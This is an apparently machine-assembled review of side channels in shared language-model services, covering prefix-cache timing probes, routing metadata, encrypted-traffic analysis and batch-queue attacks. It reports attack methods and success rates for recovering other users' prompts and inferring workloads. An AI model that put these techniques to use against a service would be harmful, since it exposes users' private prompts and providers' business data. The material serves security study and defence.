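# What routing, batching and autoscaling reveal about AI workloads and agent workflows

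## How a shared model service handles requests and who can observe it

A shared model service runs large language models on a pool of graphics processors (GPUs) and sells access to them. Customers share the hardware and pay by the token (a word or piece of a word). Because the hardware is expensive, the operator saves money by keeping the results of work that several requests have in common, processing many requests at once, sending easy requests to cheap models and switching machines off when demand falls. Each of these measures makes the handling of a request depend on its contents or on what other customers are doing at the time. Encryption hides the text of prompts and answers, but not how long an answer took, how large its pieces were or which model appears on the bill. Anyone who can observe those things has a side channel, an unintended signal that reveals something about hidden data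 or activity.

This kind of leak can reveal text or facts about activity. One such fact is a service's workload composition, the mix of requests it handles by model, type of task, length and rate. Another is the workflow structure of an agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action (such as running a command or searching the web), reads the result and chooses again. Workflow structure is the order, number, timing and branching of the model and tool calls an agent makes for one task. How either fact could become visible from outside the service depends on fairly ordinary engineering.

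### From gateway to streamed answer

Suppose a coding assistant sends a prompt of several thousand tokens. A gateway receives it, checks the account (usually called a tenant when it shares a service with others), applies the account's rate limits and opens a log entry. In many services, a model router then chooses which model answers, typically a cheap one for requests that look easy and a strong one for the rest. The request skips this step if the client names the model itself. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) points out that the router's choice depends by design on the request's content, so the name of the chosen model carries information about the prompt.

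A popular model runs as many copies at once, called instances, each on its own GPU or group of GPUs. A load balancer chooses which instance serves each request. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial platform where the balancer finds the few least loaded instances and picks the one likely to hold the most reusable work for the prompt. The choice therefore depends on other users' demand and on the prompt's opening text. The request then joins a queue on that instance, and its wait depends on how much work is ahead of it.

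The model first reads the whole prompt (prefill), then produces the answer one token at a time (decode). The serving engine, the program that runs the model, advances both phases in engine steps. Each step is one pass of the model over the current batch of requests, and a token budget limits how many tokens it can process. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) read the code and documentation of the mainstream engines and found that all of them use steps. Each step first serves the requests already running, processing one token for each request in decode and the rest of the prompt for any request still in prefill. It then admits waiting requests, by default in order of arrival, until the budget runs out. The next step starts at once if any work is waiting. On one common GPU, the open-source engine vLLM allows 2,048 tokens and 256 requests per step by default.

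The engine keeps the intermediate results of prefill, known as the KV cache, and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same text, so it doesn't have to process that text again. The store of reusable results is called the prefix cache. vLLM splits prompts into blocks of 16 tokens and computes a key for each block from its tokens and the previous block's key. A prompt can therefore match only from its beginning, block by block, up to the first difference. Providers say they keep cached prefixes for about five minutes to 24 hours. vLLM's *prefix caching* documentation also describes a salt, a value that a request can add to the first block's key so that only requests with the same salt share its blocks.

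Under these rules, one tenant's requests can change how long an unrelated tenant waits. Suppose the budget is 2,048 tokens and 48 requests are in decode, which leaves 2,000 tokens for new prompts. Two prompts are waiting, the first with 1,200 tokens and the second with 1,500. The first fits, but the second gets only 800 tokens in this step and its other 700 in the next, so its answer begins one step later. Now suppose the cache already holds the first 1,024 tokens (64 blocks) of the first prompt because somebody else sent the same text, perhaps hours ago. The first prompt then needs only 176 tokens of work, so the second fits whole and its sender gets a reply one step sooner.

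Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. In Nixon and colleagues' data, it grows mainly with input length, whereas total duration follows output length. A cache hit shortens the time to first token, most visibly for long prompts, but some delay remains. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model must still relate every new token to everything before it, so with C cached tokens and U new ones, the remaining attention work grows roughly as U(C + U).

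Requests in a batch also affect each other's speed during decode. They all advance together, one step at a time, and a step takes longer when the batch contains long contexts. Chang and colleagues measured a request with a 10,000-token context at 8.01 milliseconds per output token when it ran alone, 11.08 milliseconds alongside one request with a 128,000-token context, and 14.39 milliseconds alongside two such requests.

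In very large deployments, the speed of one tenant's answer can depend on requests running on other machines. Operators may run prefill and decode on separate pools of workers, and decode workers that share parts of one model have to synchronise at every token. *Load Balancing with Evolving Workloads in Large-Scale Language Model Serving* (Chen, Bu and colleagues, 2026) defines a request's load as its prompt length plus one for each decode step it has completed, and a worker's load as the sum over its requests. Loads rise gradually and then drop abruptly when a request finishes, at a time not known in advance, and workers with lighter loads wait for the one with the heaviest. On Huawei's production platform, this waiting took about 40% of execution time.

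Many services stream the answer back during decoding. In the test system used in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), the server sends each decoded chunk of text as a separate message. Encryption doesn't hide the size of each message, which depends on the length of the chunk, or the gap before the next one, which depends on the speed of decoding.

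Meanwhile, an autoscaler starts and stops instances as demand changes. Nixon and colleagues followed one popular model for two months. Its request rate stayed roughly level, but the number of active instances fell in step with the tokens processed per hour. The size of the pool therefore depends on how much work all tenants send, which a count of requests alone doesn't measure. If no instance is ready, a request has to wait for one to start and load its model. This wait, called a cold start, can last tens of seconds to minutes on services that scale down to zero, according to *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026).

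### How traffic differs in production

All of this would reveal little if requests were alike. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests to 12 models over four months on Alibaba Cloud's model platform. Nixon and colleagues studied 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users to 9,174 models over the year to April 2026, and their released data carry the name of the company Chutes. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) offers a smaller but more detailed record of coding agents, with about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work.

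Input and output lengths distinguish the kinds of traffic quite well. On the Chutes platform, a model popular for coding agents received long inputs and returned short outputs, a reasoning model produced the longest outputs, and a model used mostly for chat and role-play fell in between. In Alibaba's reasoning traffic, the hidden reasoning could average four times the length of the visible answer. Requests with images have an extra delay because the service must download, resize and encode the images before prefill. Half of the image requests spent 75% of their time to first token on these steps.

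*The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) sets production traces side by side. The figures below are averages.

| Traffic | Period | Model calls per session | Input tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business API | 2 hours | 1.0 | 900 |
| Open-ended chat | 2 hours | 1.9 | 2,300 |
| Questions over retrieved documents | 42 days | 1.9 | 3,600 |
| Coding agent | 2 hours | 1.6 | 5,700 |
| Coding agents (TraceLab) | 8 months | 83.4 | 154,000 |

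The two coding rows differ by a factor of about fifty in calls per session. A two-hour window cuts long sessions short, which may explain part of the gap, but the difference is still a reason not to assume that all coding workloads share one recognisable profile. The mix of requests also changes over time. Over the year that Nixon and colleagues studied, the median output fell from a few hundred tokens to under one hundred, while inputs stayed in the thousands.

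The second difference is burstiness, usually measured by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their mean. It is 1 for independent random arrivals and higher for clustered ones. Xiang and colleagues found values above 1 for general-purpose models, which they attributed partly to programs that submit requests in batches. Values for role-play and reasoning traffic stayed close to or below 1.

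Cache reuse also differs between workloads. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025) examines a business trace in which single-turn requests produced 97% of the cache hits, because applications put the same standing instructions in front of every question. Hits between different users were rare, but an attacker can create one deliberately by sending a text they suspect another user has sent. For the coding agents in TraceLab, the cache supplied 95.7% of all input tokens. The median call read about 119,000 tokens from the cache, added 875 new ones and produced 214. Most of the misses came after a person had paused to read, think and type for longer than the cache kept its contents, so misses also reflect the user's working rhythm.

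An operator has commercial reasons to keep such figures private. For one of Alibaba's models, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. Xiang and colleagues traced a fall in the average input length between midnight and morning to a single large client, which sent short prompts and was raising its request rate. In the image traffic, one client sent only pictures of about 1,200 tokens each, and when its rate rose nine hours into the record, the whole service's image load jumped. Xiang and colleagues worked from internal logs, whereas an outsider would first have to estimate the totals. But when so few clients dominate, the totals largely reflect those clients' business. Citing confidentiality, Xiang and colleagues released fitted parameters and sanitised data instead of full samples.

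Workflow structure varies at least as much. Zhu and colleagues divide agent activity into sessions, the user's requests within a session, and steps. A step is one model call and the tool calls it triggers. A request took 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls on average, but the median request needed only two tool calls and the 99th-percentile request needed 113. Chang and colleagues describe an execution as one path through a graph of chains, branches, loops and parallel subtasks. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found some regularity in that path, with agents reading and exploring early on, then shifting towards executing and writing. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) found that waiting times and later cache reuse differed between categories of tool on a platform with more than 10,000 GPUs.

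The pauses have a pattern too. In a day of production traffic from a coding agent, with 35,037 sessions, Chang and colleagues found that the median session was executing for only 20% of its lifetime. Most idle intervals lasted between one and ten minutes, the cache expired after five minutes, and 59.4% of sessions lost cached work at least once. These studies show that such patterns exist, but they were designed to improve serving and included no attempt to recover the patterns from outside.

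### Three observers

A co-tenant is another account on the same service. It can see when each piece of the answer to its own requests arrives and what it contains, along with the usage fields, status codes, headers and its billing records. Sun and Xiao assume it has a few ordinary accounts and stays within their rate limits. They note that it can measure the engine's token budget by sending a burst of requests to an idle instance, because the first tokens come back in clusters, one cluster per step. It cannot see other tenants' requests, who sent them or how many there are. It can learn about other tenants only through effects on its own requests, but these are enough to test whether a shared cache holds a particular text. Commercial services limit this by separating caches by organisation, workspace or account, though a reseller may serve many clients through one account.

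A passive observer on the network path, such as an internet provider or an eavesdropper on the local network, records encrypted packets without changing them. Pouryousef and colleagues reduce each recording to a list of times, sizes and directions, so their observer has no prompts, answers or network addresses. Leaving out the addresses is cautious, because a real eavesdropper would normally have them. However, the researchers also assume that the observer can tell where one interaction ends and the next begins, which may be harder in practice. The observer also cannot see the queue, the cache or the provider's internal records. In a multi-agent system, it misses the messages between agents, and a tool that runs on the user's own machine appears only as a gap between model calls.

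People who can read the logs or bills don't need to infer activity from timing, because the service records it. Chen surveyed eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms and found at least six that can record the model, time and caller of each request even when content logging is off. Two of them, OpenRouter and LiteLLM, do so by default. Administrators see an entry for each request, while finance staff see totals by model and by hour or day, which don't show the order of requests within each period. Neither group sees the prompts or answers, but the metadata can be kept longer than the text. The self-hosted version of Helicone, a logging gateway, sets a three-month expiry only on request and response bodies.

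Such a log can be used to guess which requests belong to the same conversation, even without prompts or session identifiers. The Chutes trace has neither, but it contains start and end times, the instance, token counts, time to first token and, for the last two months, cached tokens. Nixon and colleagues needed sessions for a cache simulation, so they reconstructed them from the trace. For each request, they searched the same user's ten most recent earlier requests for one to the same model and endpoint whose input and output together were shorter than the new input, and took the closest fit as the previous turn. They could not check these links against the true sessions using the trace.

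### Three measures of leakage

Studies of the three observers score success differently. Sun and Xiao use the one-shot advantage, which is the probability that an attacker who probes the cache once answers "cached" when the text is cached, minus the probability that the attacker answers "cached" when it is not. An attacker who answers "cached" for 90 of 100 cached texts and 5 of 100 uncached texts has an advantage of 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. An attacker who always answers "cached" scores 1 − 1 = 0.

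Pouryousef and colleagues sort traffic into several classes and report balanced accuracy, which is the share of each class that is classified correctly, averaged over the classes so that common ones do not dominate. Suppose an observer sees 90 chat requests and 10 agent requests. A classifier that labels everything "chat" is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, no better than guessing. A classifier that recognises 81 of the chat requests and 7 of the agent requests is right only 88% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is (90% + 70%) / 2 = 80%. With ten classes, guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 10%.

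Chen uses the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose a model router sends 40% of medical requests and 70% of other requests to the strong model, and the rest to a cheap one. An observer takes use of the cheap model as a sign that a request is medical. If we pick one medical request and one other request at random, the probability that the medical one goes to the cheap model and the other to the strong model is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The probability that both go to the same model is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46. These ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.42 + 0.46/2 = 0.65. Chen proves that, for a single two-way decision, the AUC is one half plus half the difference between the rates at which the two kinds of request go to the cheap model.

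For a single yes-or-no signal, the three measures are the same quantity on different scales. An advantage of 0.85 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 92.5% and an AUC of 0.925, while the router in the last example gives an advantage of only 0.30. None of the measures accounts for how rare the target is. If one candidate text in a thousand is in the cache, the attacker with an advantage of 0.85 will average about 50 false alarms and 0.9 correct detections per thousand texts, so fewer than one in fifty of its "cached" answers will be right. How much this matters depends on whether the attacker is testing one well-founded suspicion or searching a long list.

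## Cache hits and what they reveal about other users' prompts

A shared prefix cache lets an attacker test a guess about another user's prompt. If the attacker sends the guessed text and the first token comes back unusually fast, someone has probably sent that text already. For a prompt of 5,000 tokens whose first 4,750 are cached, the attention work, roughly new tokens times total length, falls from 5,000 × 5,000 to 250 × 5,000, a twentieth as much. The delay falls by less because the request still has to cross the network and wait in the queue. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports a reduction in time to first token of up to 80%.

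vLLM compares prompts in blocks of 16 tokens, so a match can be partial. The time saved grows with the number of matching blocks, so the delay gives an attacker some information about how much of a guess was right. In principle, the attacker could extend a correct guess one block at a time, but a block matches only if all 16 tokens are correct. If every unknown token had ten plausible values, a block with one unknown token would leave ten candidates to try, while a block with sixteen would leave 10^16. Attacks on such a cache therefore work best when the attacker already knows most of the text, as with a form letter that contains a name.

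Commercial services match in coarser steps. On Azure, Microsoft requires the first 1,024 tokens to be identical and then counts matches in steps of 128. OpenAI has the same minimum for GPT-5.6 and later models, but it saves a prefix only at certain breakpoints, such as the end of a message or a place the developer has marked. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a similar scheme for Claude, with a minimum of 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model. With breakpoints, a guess that goes wrong in the middle of a message produces no cache hit for the correct part of that message, so discovering unknown text is much harder than recognising known text.

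### What a hit shows

A hit shows that somebody who shares the cache sent a prompt beginning with the same text, recently enough for the entry to survive. It doesn't show who sent it, why, how many times or what came after the matching part. The sender may even be the attacker, because testing a text also puts it in the cache. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes it difficult to improve accuracy by repeating a measurement. If the cache lifetime is five minutes, a second test of the same text means little until at least five minutes after the first, unless the attacker can clear the cache in between. A miss is even less conclusive, because the entry may have expired or may be on a different machine.

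To learn which workloads a service runs, the text of a prompt matters more than who sent it. Anyone who obtains an application's standing instructions, or the tool definitions that an agent puts at the start of its prompts, can test whether the service has cached them. A hit shows that the application or agent framework was in use on the service within the cache's lifetime.

An agent can accidentally prevent such matches by including details in its prompts that an outsider would also have to guess. In Claude Code, the system prompt contains the file paths of the agent's memory, and the conversation opens with the working directory, platform, shell and operating system version. Anthropic notes that two sessions in different directories therefore miss each other's cache.

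If the outsider did guess them, a hit would help identify both the application and its version, since a new release of Claude Code, for example, usually changes the system prompt or the tool definitions. Subagents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a task, have their own instructions and tools, so a hit on those would show that somebody's workflow branches. These are inferences from how the prompts are built. The attacks described below tried to recover the text of prompts and didn't try to establish which applications were in use.

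### An audit of 17 providers

In September and early October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested whether commercial services shared caches between customers. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else could have sent by chance. To try to produce hits, they sent a prompt from one account, then sent one from a second account with the same first 95% but a different ending. To produce misses, they sent a fresh random prompt from the second account. If the two accounts don't share a cache, both procedures produce only misses, so the delays follow the same distribution.

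Gu and colleagues collected 250 delays from each procedure and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, using a significance threshold of one in a hundred million. They tested a single account first, then two accounts in the same organisation, then two unconnected accounts, and continued only with services where they had already found caching.

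Tests detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. Seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate) shared a cache between unrelated customers. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache was for an embedding model, which turns text into numerical vectors for uses such as search. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies had documented.

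A test on hundreds of samples can detect a timing difference too small to help an attacker who has only one sample. The audit therefore also measured average precision, which is the share of "cached" answers that are correct, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. Guessing scores about 0.5 here because the two procedures contributed equal numbers of samples. Most services scored around 0.8, with a range of 0.70 to 1.00. Some errors came from routing, because a request that reaches a server without the cached text misses the cache even if its prefix matches. The embedding models at OpenAI and Azure showed a significant difference only when the first account had sent its prompt 25 times, probably because requests went to random servers with separate caches. Scores were fairly stable for prompts above about 1,000 tokens and fell towards 0.5 as the prompt or its matching part became shorter.

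Gu and colleagues knew they had produced cache hits on DeepSeek's service because it reported how many tokens came from the cache, but they found no measurable difference in delay between hits and misses. They also failed to recover unknown prompts token by token on any service. They couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and after a single wrong token the prefix no longer matches, so every later guess fails too.

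The audit also revealed that OpenAI's embedding model is a decoder-only transformer, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The model reused cached prefixes under different endings, which is possible only if each token depends solely on the tokens before it, as in a decoder-only transformer.

Gu and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing across organisations or updating their documentation. The count of seven is therefore from 2024 and may not match the number of vulnerable services today.

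### The attacks of 2024 and early 2025

Around the same time, three groups showed that cache hits could expose the wording of prompts. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, used time to first token to tell whether one more token was cached, with 99% accuracy in their experiments. They recovered system prompts with 89% accuracy, using an average of 111 requests per token. Gu and colleagues doubted that the attack would work against real services, because it ran locally without network delay, relied on knowledge of the distribution of prompts and cleared the cache between measurements.

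Song and colleagues also attacked semantic caches, which return a stored answer when a new question means roughly the same as an old one. A hit reveals the old question's topic rather than its exact wording, and the topic is more useful to someone studying workload composition. They distinguished hits from misses in GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, with 81.4% accuracy after one trial and 95.4% after five.

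The InputSnatch attack (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) recovered whole 16-token blocks from vLLM. Song and colleagues note that the attacker must know the prompt's template in advance. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) reports that InputSnatch recovered 62% of inputs exactly in a medical setting and between 43% and 100% for different types of legal query.

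*I Know What You Asked*, presented by Wu, Zhang and colleagues in February 2025, describes PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order in which answers return. The open-source engine SGLang by default served the waiting request with the longest cached match first. When an attacker had several candidates in the queue, the correct one came back before the others, even if it matched by only one more token. The attack therefore doesn't require measuring tiny delays, but it depends on that scheduling rule.

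On a 13-billion-parameter model, Wu and colleagues recovered all or part of the user's input in 99% of cases when they knew the template, and all or part of the prompt in 95% when they knew nothing. These rates are generous because they count partial recovery as success. More tellingly, 60 requests were enough to uncover a user's gender, age, weight and height when the template was known.

It is harder to say whether real prompts contain much worth recovering. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) ran a detector of personal information over four public collections of prompts. It flagged 19% to 27% of the prompts in three collections of conversations and 76% in a collection of training instructions. A small language model then filled in the hidden details correctly in 23% to 53% of the flagged prompts, depending on the collection. These figures probably overstate the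 danger, because publicly known names count as personal information, as in a request to summarise an article about Barack Obama's visit to Berlin.

### Who shares a cache now

The large providers now keep their customers' caches separate, according to their documentation. Providers differ in where they draw the boundary between caches and in how long they keep an entry.

| Service | Who shares a cache | How long entries last |
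|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | One organisation, within one processing region | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours |
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI | One subscription | 5–10 idle minutes and at most an hour, or up to 24 hours |
| Claude on Anthropic's own API | One workspace within an organisation | 5 minutes or 1 hour, renewed by each use |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | One organisation | 5 minutes or 1 hour, depending on the model |
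| vLLM with default settings | Everyone who uses the server | Until the memory is needed |

For Claude models on Google Cloud, Anthropic gives the boundary as the organisation, while Google Cloud gives it as the project, which is narrower. The last row matters for companies that host their own models. Pennas and colleagues note that vLLM separates users' cache entries only if the operator adds a salt to the cache keys.

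These boundaries don't separate people who reach the service through the same account. Song and colleagues inferred which documents another user had processed in an application that sent all its users' requests under the developer's account. OpenAI now warns developers about "cache-hit probing" between their own users and lets them assign each user a separate cache key.

Inside an organisation, a curious colleague may not need timing to detect a cache hit. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic report the number of cached tokens with each response, so anyone who calls the service directly can see a hit in the usage fields. Load and network delay don't affect that number. Users of a chatbot built on the service usually see only the answer and have to rely on its timing.

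Some caches also last longer than they used to. OpenAI typically cleared entries after 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity, and always within an hour, when it launched prompt caching. A lifetime of 12 or 24 hours gives an attacker more time to find a cached text, but makes a hit much less useful for working out when somebody sent it.

### What weakens the signal

When strangers share a cache, an attacker who relies on timing still has to tell a fast answer from a slow one. Pennas and colleagues measured how difficult this is for models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters by calculating how much the distributions of delays for hits and misses overlap, from 0% (no overlap) to 100% (identical distributions).

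Longer prefixes and larger models reduced the overlap between hit and miss times, because a hit then saves more work. On the smallest model, prefill took so little time that hits and misses looked almost the same. A 7-billion-parameter model showed a smaller gap on an H100 than on the older A100, because the faster chip shortened the misses. Higher request rates made the attack harder, because waiting in queues and batches took up more of the delay and hid the time saved by the cache. At high rates, hits and misses became nearly indistinguishable for every model on both GPUs.

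The effect of model size may not carry over to commercial services. Gu and colleagues tested all sizes of the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models on Fireworks and found no clear relationship between size and average precision. One possible reason is that a provider spreads large models over more GPUs, which makes cache misses faster, whereas Pennas and colleagues ran every model except the largest on a single GPU. Neither study tested this explanation.

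Abu Bakar examined the effect of load more closely on a vLLM server running an 8-billion-parameter model while its regular users continued to work. The main measure was Cohen's d, the difference between the average delays for misses and hits divided by the spread of the delays. With only the regular users present, d was 0.78. Adding two programs that sent requests continuously cut it to 0.21, so even this much sustained load removed most of the signal. With four and eight programs, d was 0.14 and 0.08, but these further drops were too small to distinguish from chance.

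A longer experiment varied how much of each test request ran during the extra load. In each trial, Abu Bakar timed a text before and after it was cached and checked whether the cached version was faster.

| Overlap with extra load | AUC | Correct order in one trial | Correct majority in nine trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.650 | 69.5% | 89.5% |
| 61% | 0.531 | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| 99.5% | 0.574 | 58.4% | 69.9% |

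The signal was weakest at intermediate load and recovered slightly when the server was constantly busy. The same ordering appeared when Abu Bakar alternated between no load, intermediate load and full load, so a change in the regular traffic is a less likely cause. A plausible explanation is that intermittent load slows only one request of a pair, whereas constant load slows both. Consistent with this, variation in the number of simultaneous requests predicted a weak signal better than the amount of overlap did (correlations with d of −0.42 and −0.11).

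The nine-trial column is calculated from the single-trial rate and assumes the trials are independent. A real attacker would struggle to run independent trials, because the first test puts the text in the cache. However, the experiment may understate the risk for long prompts, because the server accepted at most 4,096 tokens, far fewer than the coding agents in TraceLab typically reused in a single call. If the gap keeps growing with prefix length, as Pennas and colleagues found, a hit on a long agent prompt should be much easier to detect.

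Load also reduced d from 3.42 to 0.51 when Abu Bakar ran vLLM across two machines. Two small tests with SGLang showed no significant change, but they ran on GPUs already busy with production work, so they had no baseline without load.

The signal varied even without extra load. On the main server, d was 1.13 in the first session and 0.25 in a later one, possibly because the regular users were more active then. An attacker can wait for a quiet period, so Abu Bakar advises operators not to treat a busy server as protection.

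## Batch timing and what queued requests reveal about the load

Load makes cache hits harder to detect, but an outsider may also want to measure the load itself. An hourly record of it could help a competitor estimate the service's sales. A co-tenant can try to measure load by timing its own requests, which wait in the same queue as everyone else's.

### What a queue reveals

Kadloor, Kiyavash and Venkitasubramaniam (2013) analysed the basic problem for routers and shared processors in *Mitigating Timing Side Channel in Shared Schedulers*. They consider a server that handles one job at a time, in order of arrival, for two users, Alice and Bob. Bob regularly sends very small jobs to find out when Alice sends hers. Suppose each of Alice's jobs takes one second and Bob's take almost no time. If Bob's job comes back at once, the server was idle. If it comes back after 0.6 seconds, the server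 still had 0.6 seconds of Alice's work to do. Kadloor and colleagues prove that Bob can work out exactly how many jobs Alice sent in each interval by comparing successive delays. On a real home internet line, they found that the round-trip times of test messages to Alice's router followed her traffic as she browsed a website.

Bob would learn nothing if the server reserved every second time slot for Alice and left it empty when she had no work, but this would waste capacity. If the two users need 20% and 45% of the server's time, the formulas in the same paper imply that jobs finish an average of 1.9 job lengths after they arrive when the server works in order of arrival, and 8.4 with reserved slots.

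Most schedulers never idle while work is waiting, a property called work conservation. Kadloor and Kiyavash (2013), in *Delay optimal policies offer very little privacy*, proved a limit on how much privacy any work-conserving scheduler can offer. Round robin, which takes one job from each user in turn, reaches that limit.

Those proofs allow the attacker to send arbitrarily small jobs. *Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers* (Gong and Kiyavash, 2014) instead requires all jobs to be the same size. Suppose the user sends a job in half of all time slots, at random. The attacker can then send a job in only every second slot without overloading the server. If the server handles jobs in order of arrival, the attacker learns whether the user sent zero, one or two jobs in each pair of slots, but if there was one job, the attacker can't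 tell which slot it came in. The count contains 1.5 bits of information and the exact pattern contains 2, so 75% of the information leaks. This share approaches 100% as the user sends jobs less often, because the attacker can check more often. At such low rates, every deterministic work-conserving scheduler leaks at least half of the information.

Real networks are noisier than these models. *Packet scheduling with optional client privacy* (Beams, Kannan and Angel, 2021) reproduced the earlier router attack on a home Wi-Fi router. The attack was harder on a fast data-centre switch, but some information still leaked.

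Like a queue, a processor's memory cache can reveal load when virtual machines share it. *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) reports an early measurement of this between neighbours in a commercial cloud, Amazon's EC2. The researchers rented virtual machines and had one fill the cache with its own data, wait while its neighbour ran, and then time reading the data back. Reading took longer when the neighbour had displaced more of the data. When the researchers sent the neighbour 0, 50, 100 or 200 web requests per minute, the average reading time rose with the request rate.

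The researchers controlled both machines and chose a large web page to strengthen the effect, so a stranger's traffic would be harder to estimate. In a related test, they also saw spikes that probably came from a third customer on the same hardware. A load measurement combines the activity of everyone sharing the resource and doesn't show whose activity it was.

The LLM engines that Sun and Xiao examined are also work-conserving, but the percentages above don't apply to them directly, because an engine processes many requests in each step and the requests vary enormously in length.

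### Why a cache hit moves the whole queue

The older attacks measure what another user is doing at that moment. Sun and Xiao use the queue to find out what someone sent earlier, even if that person is offline. The attacker sends a text that may be in the cache, along with other requests, and watches when those other requests finish.

The engine fills its steps in order of arrival, so when a request's first 1,024 tokens are cached and can be skipped, every request behind it moves forward by 1,024 tokens. When 16 short requests were waiting behind such a request on an otherwise idle vLLM engine running an 8-billion-parameter model, each of the 16 finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier than it would have after a cache miss.

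Skipping the work saved the GPU only about 0.07 seconds, but the total waiting time across the 16 requests fell by about 1.1 seconds. Each request had been waiting for all of the skipped work, so each gained the full 0.07 seconds rather than a share of about 4 milliseconds. The engine stays ahead of where it would otherwise have been until it runs out of work.

Because the engine works in steps, the shift can be much larger than the work saved. A request gets its first token at the end of the step that finishes its prompt. If the waiting requests fill every step exactly, 16 extra tokens at the front push the last 16 tokens of each prompt into the next step, and each answer starts a whole step later. In a test of this case, a hit on a single 16-token block moved seven of eight waiting requests by 156 to 162 milliseconds. The last one moved by only about 30 milliseconds because its leftover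 tokens needed only a short step.

An attacker using the delay of the request that hit the cache had an advantage of only 0.07, compared with 0.987 for one using the requests queued behind it. A provider that delays cache hits to make them look like misses therefore doesn't remove the signal from those later requests.

Cache hits also speed up answers already in decode. Sun and Xiao found that with 16 such answers running, the next six tokens of each arrived 8 to 279 milliseconds sooner after hits of 256 to 4,096 tokens.

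A shared cache can also slow a request down. On a model that combines two kinds of attention, vLLM sometimes stops prefill at the point where another account's cached text ends, to store an extra result there. A request that gained nothing from the cache then took 11 to 25 milliseconds longer, and the range of delays with the other account's text cached did not overlap the range without it.

### Results on a busy instance

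Other users' requests change how long each step takes, so individual delays are hard to interpret. Pennas and colleagues found that waiting and batching can hide the time a cache hit saves. Sun and Xiao saw this too when they looked only at the request that hit. In one run, for a 1,024-token text at a quarter or half of the engine's capacity, the median delay differed by only 1 to 16 milliseconds between hits and misses, while individual delays had a standard deviation of 43 to 91 milliseconds. Across three runs, the advantage was between −0.03 and 0.19.

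In the paper's own attack, the attacker sends other requests around the one containing the tested text and checks which requests finish in the same step. A hit changes this grouping, and the change remains visible even when other users slow every step.

The researchers tested the attack by replaying a 2023 record of conversation traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud on one vLLM instance. At loads up to half of the instance's capacity, a single test of a text of 256, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens had an advantage of at least 0.98. These results come from two runs, and the second repeated the first with every setting fixed in advance. Each condition had only 37 to 66 trials, so some of the 90% confidence intervals extended down to about 0.94. An earlier version of the attack had done worse on 256-token texts, with advantages from 0.50 to 0.94.

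The attack did equally well with a different traffic record of mostly short requests. On a mixture-of-experts model, where the text determines which sub-networks are used, its advantage was at least 0.948 at loads up to half of capacity.

At half of capacity, other users sent only two or three requests per second. This rate matters because a request that arrives during the test can spoil it. The test takes at least 22 milliseconds, so if requests arrive at random at ten per second, about 80% of tests will be undisturbed. But many disturbances do no harm. In experiments with light requests, the advantage was still between 0.50 and 1.00 when at most a fifth of the tests were undisturbed.

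At three quarters of capacity, the advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, mainly because the engine had removed the text from the cache to free memory. This happened in 2% to 11% of trials when the cache was about half full, and in 26% to 32% when it was 94% full. If 30% of the texts are gone, even an otherwise perfect attacker can find only the other 70%, which gives an advantage of 0.70. The attacker's own requests also take up memory, which makes removal more likely. A provider that guarantees to keep cached text for a certain time would remove this obstacle for the attacker.

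Memory also limited the attack on other hardware and with a larger model. The figures below are advantages on a single instance.

| Model and hardware | Text length (tokens) | Quarter of capacity | Half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B on one L40S | 1,024 or 4,096 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| 8B on one H100 | 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 8B on one H100 | 16,384 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 70B on two RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
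| 70B on two RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

At half load, the text was missing from the cache in 15% to 23% of trials on the H100. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the attacker's own requests overloaded the engine and pushed the text out of the cache in 37% to 54% of trials.

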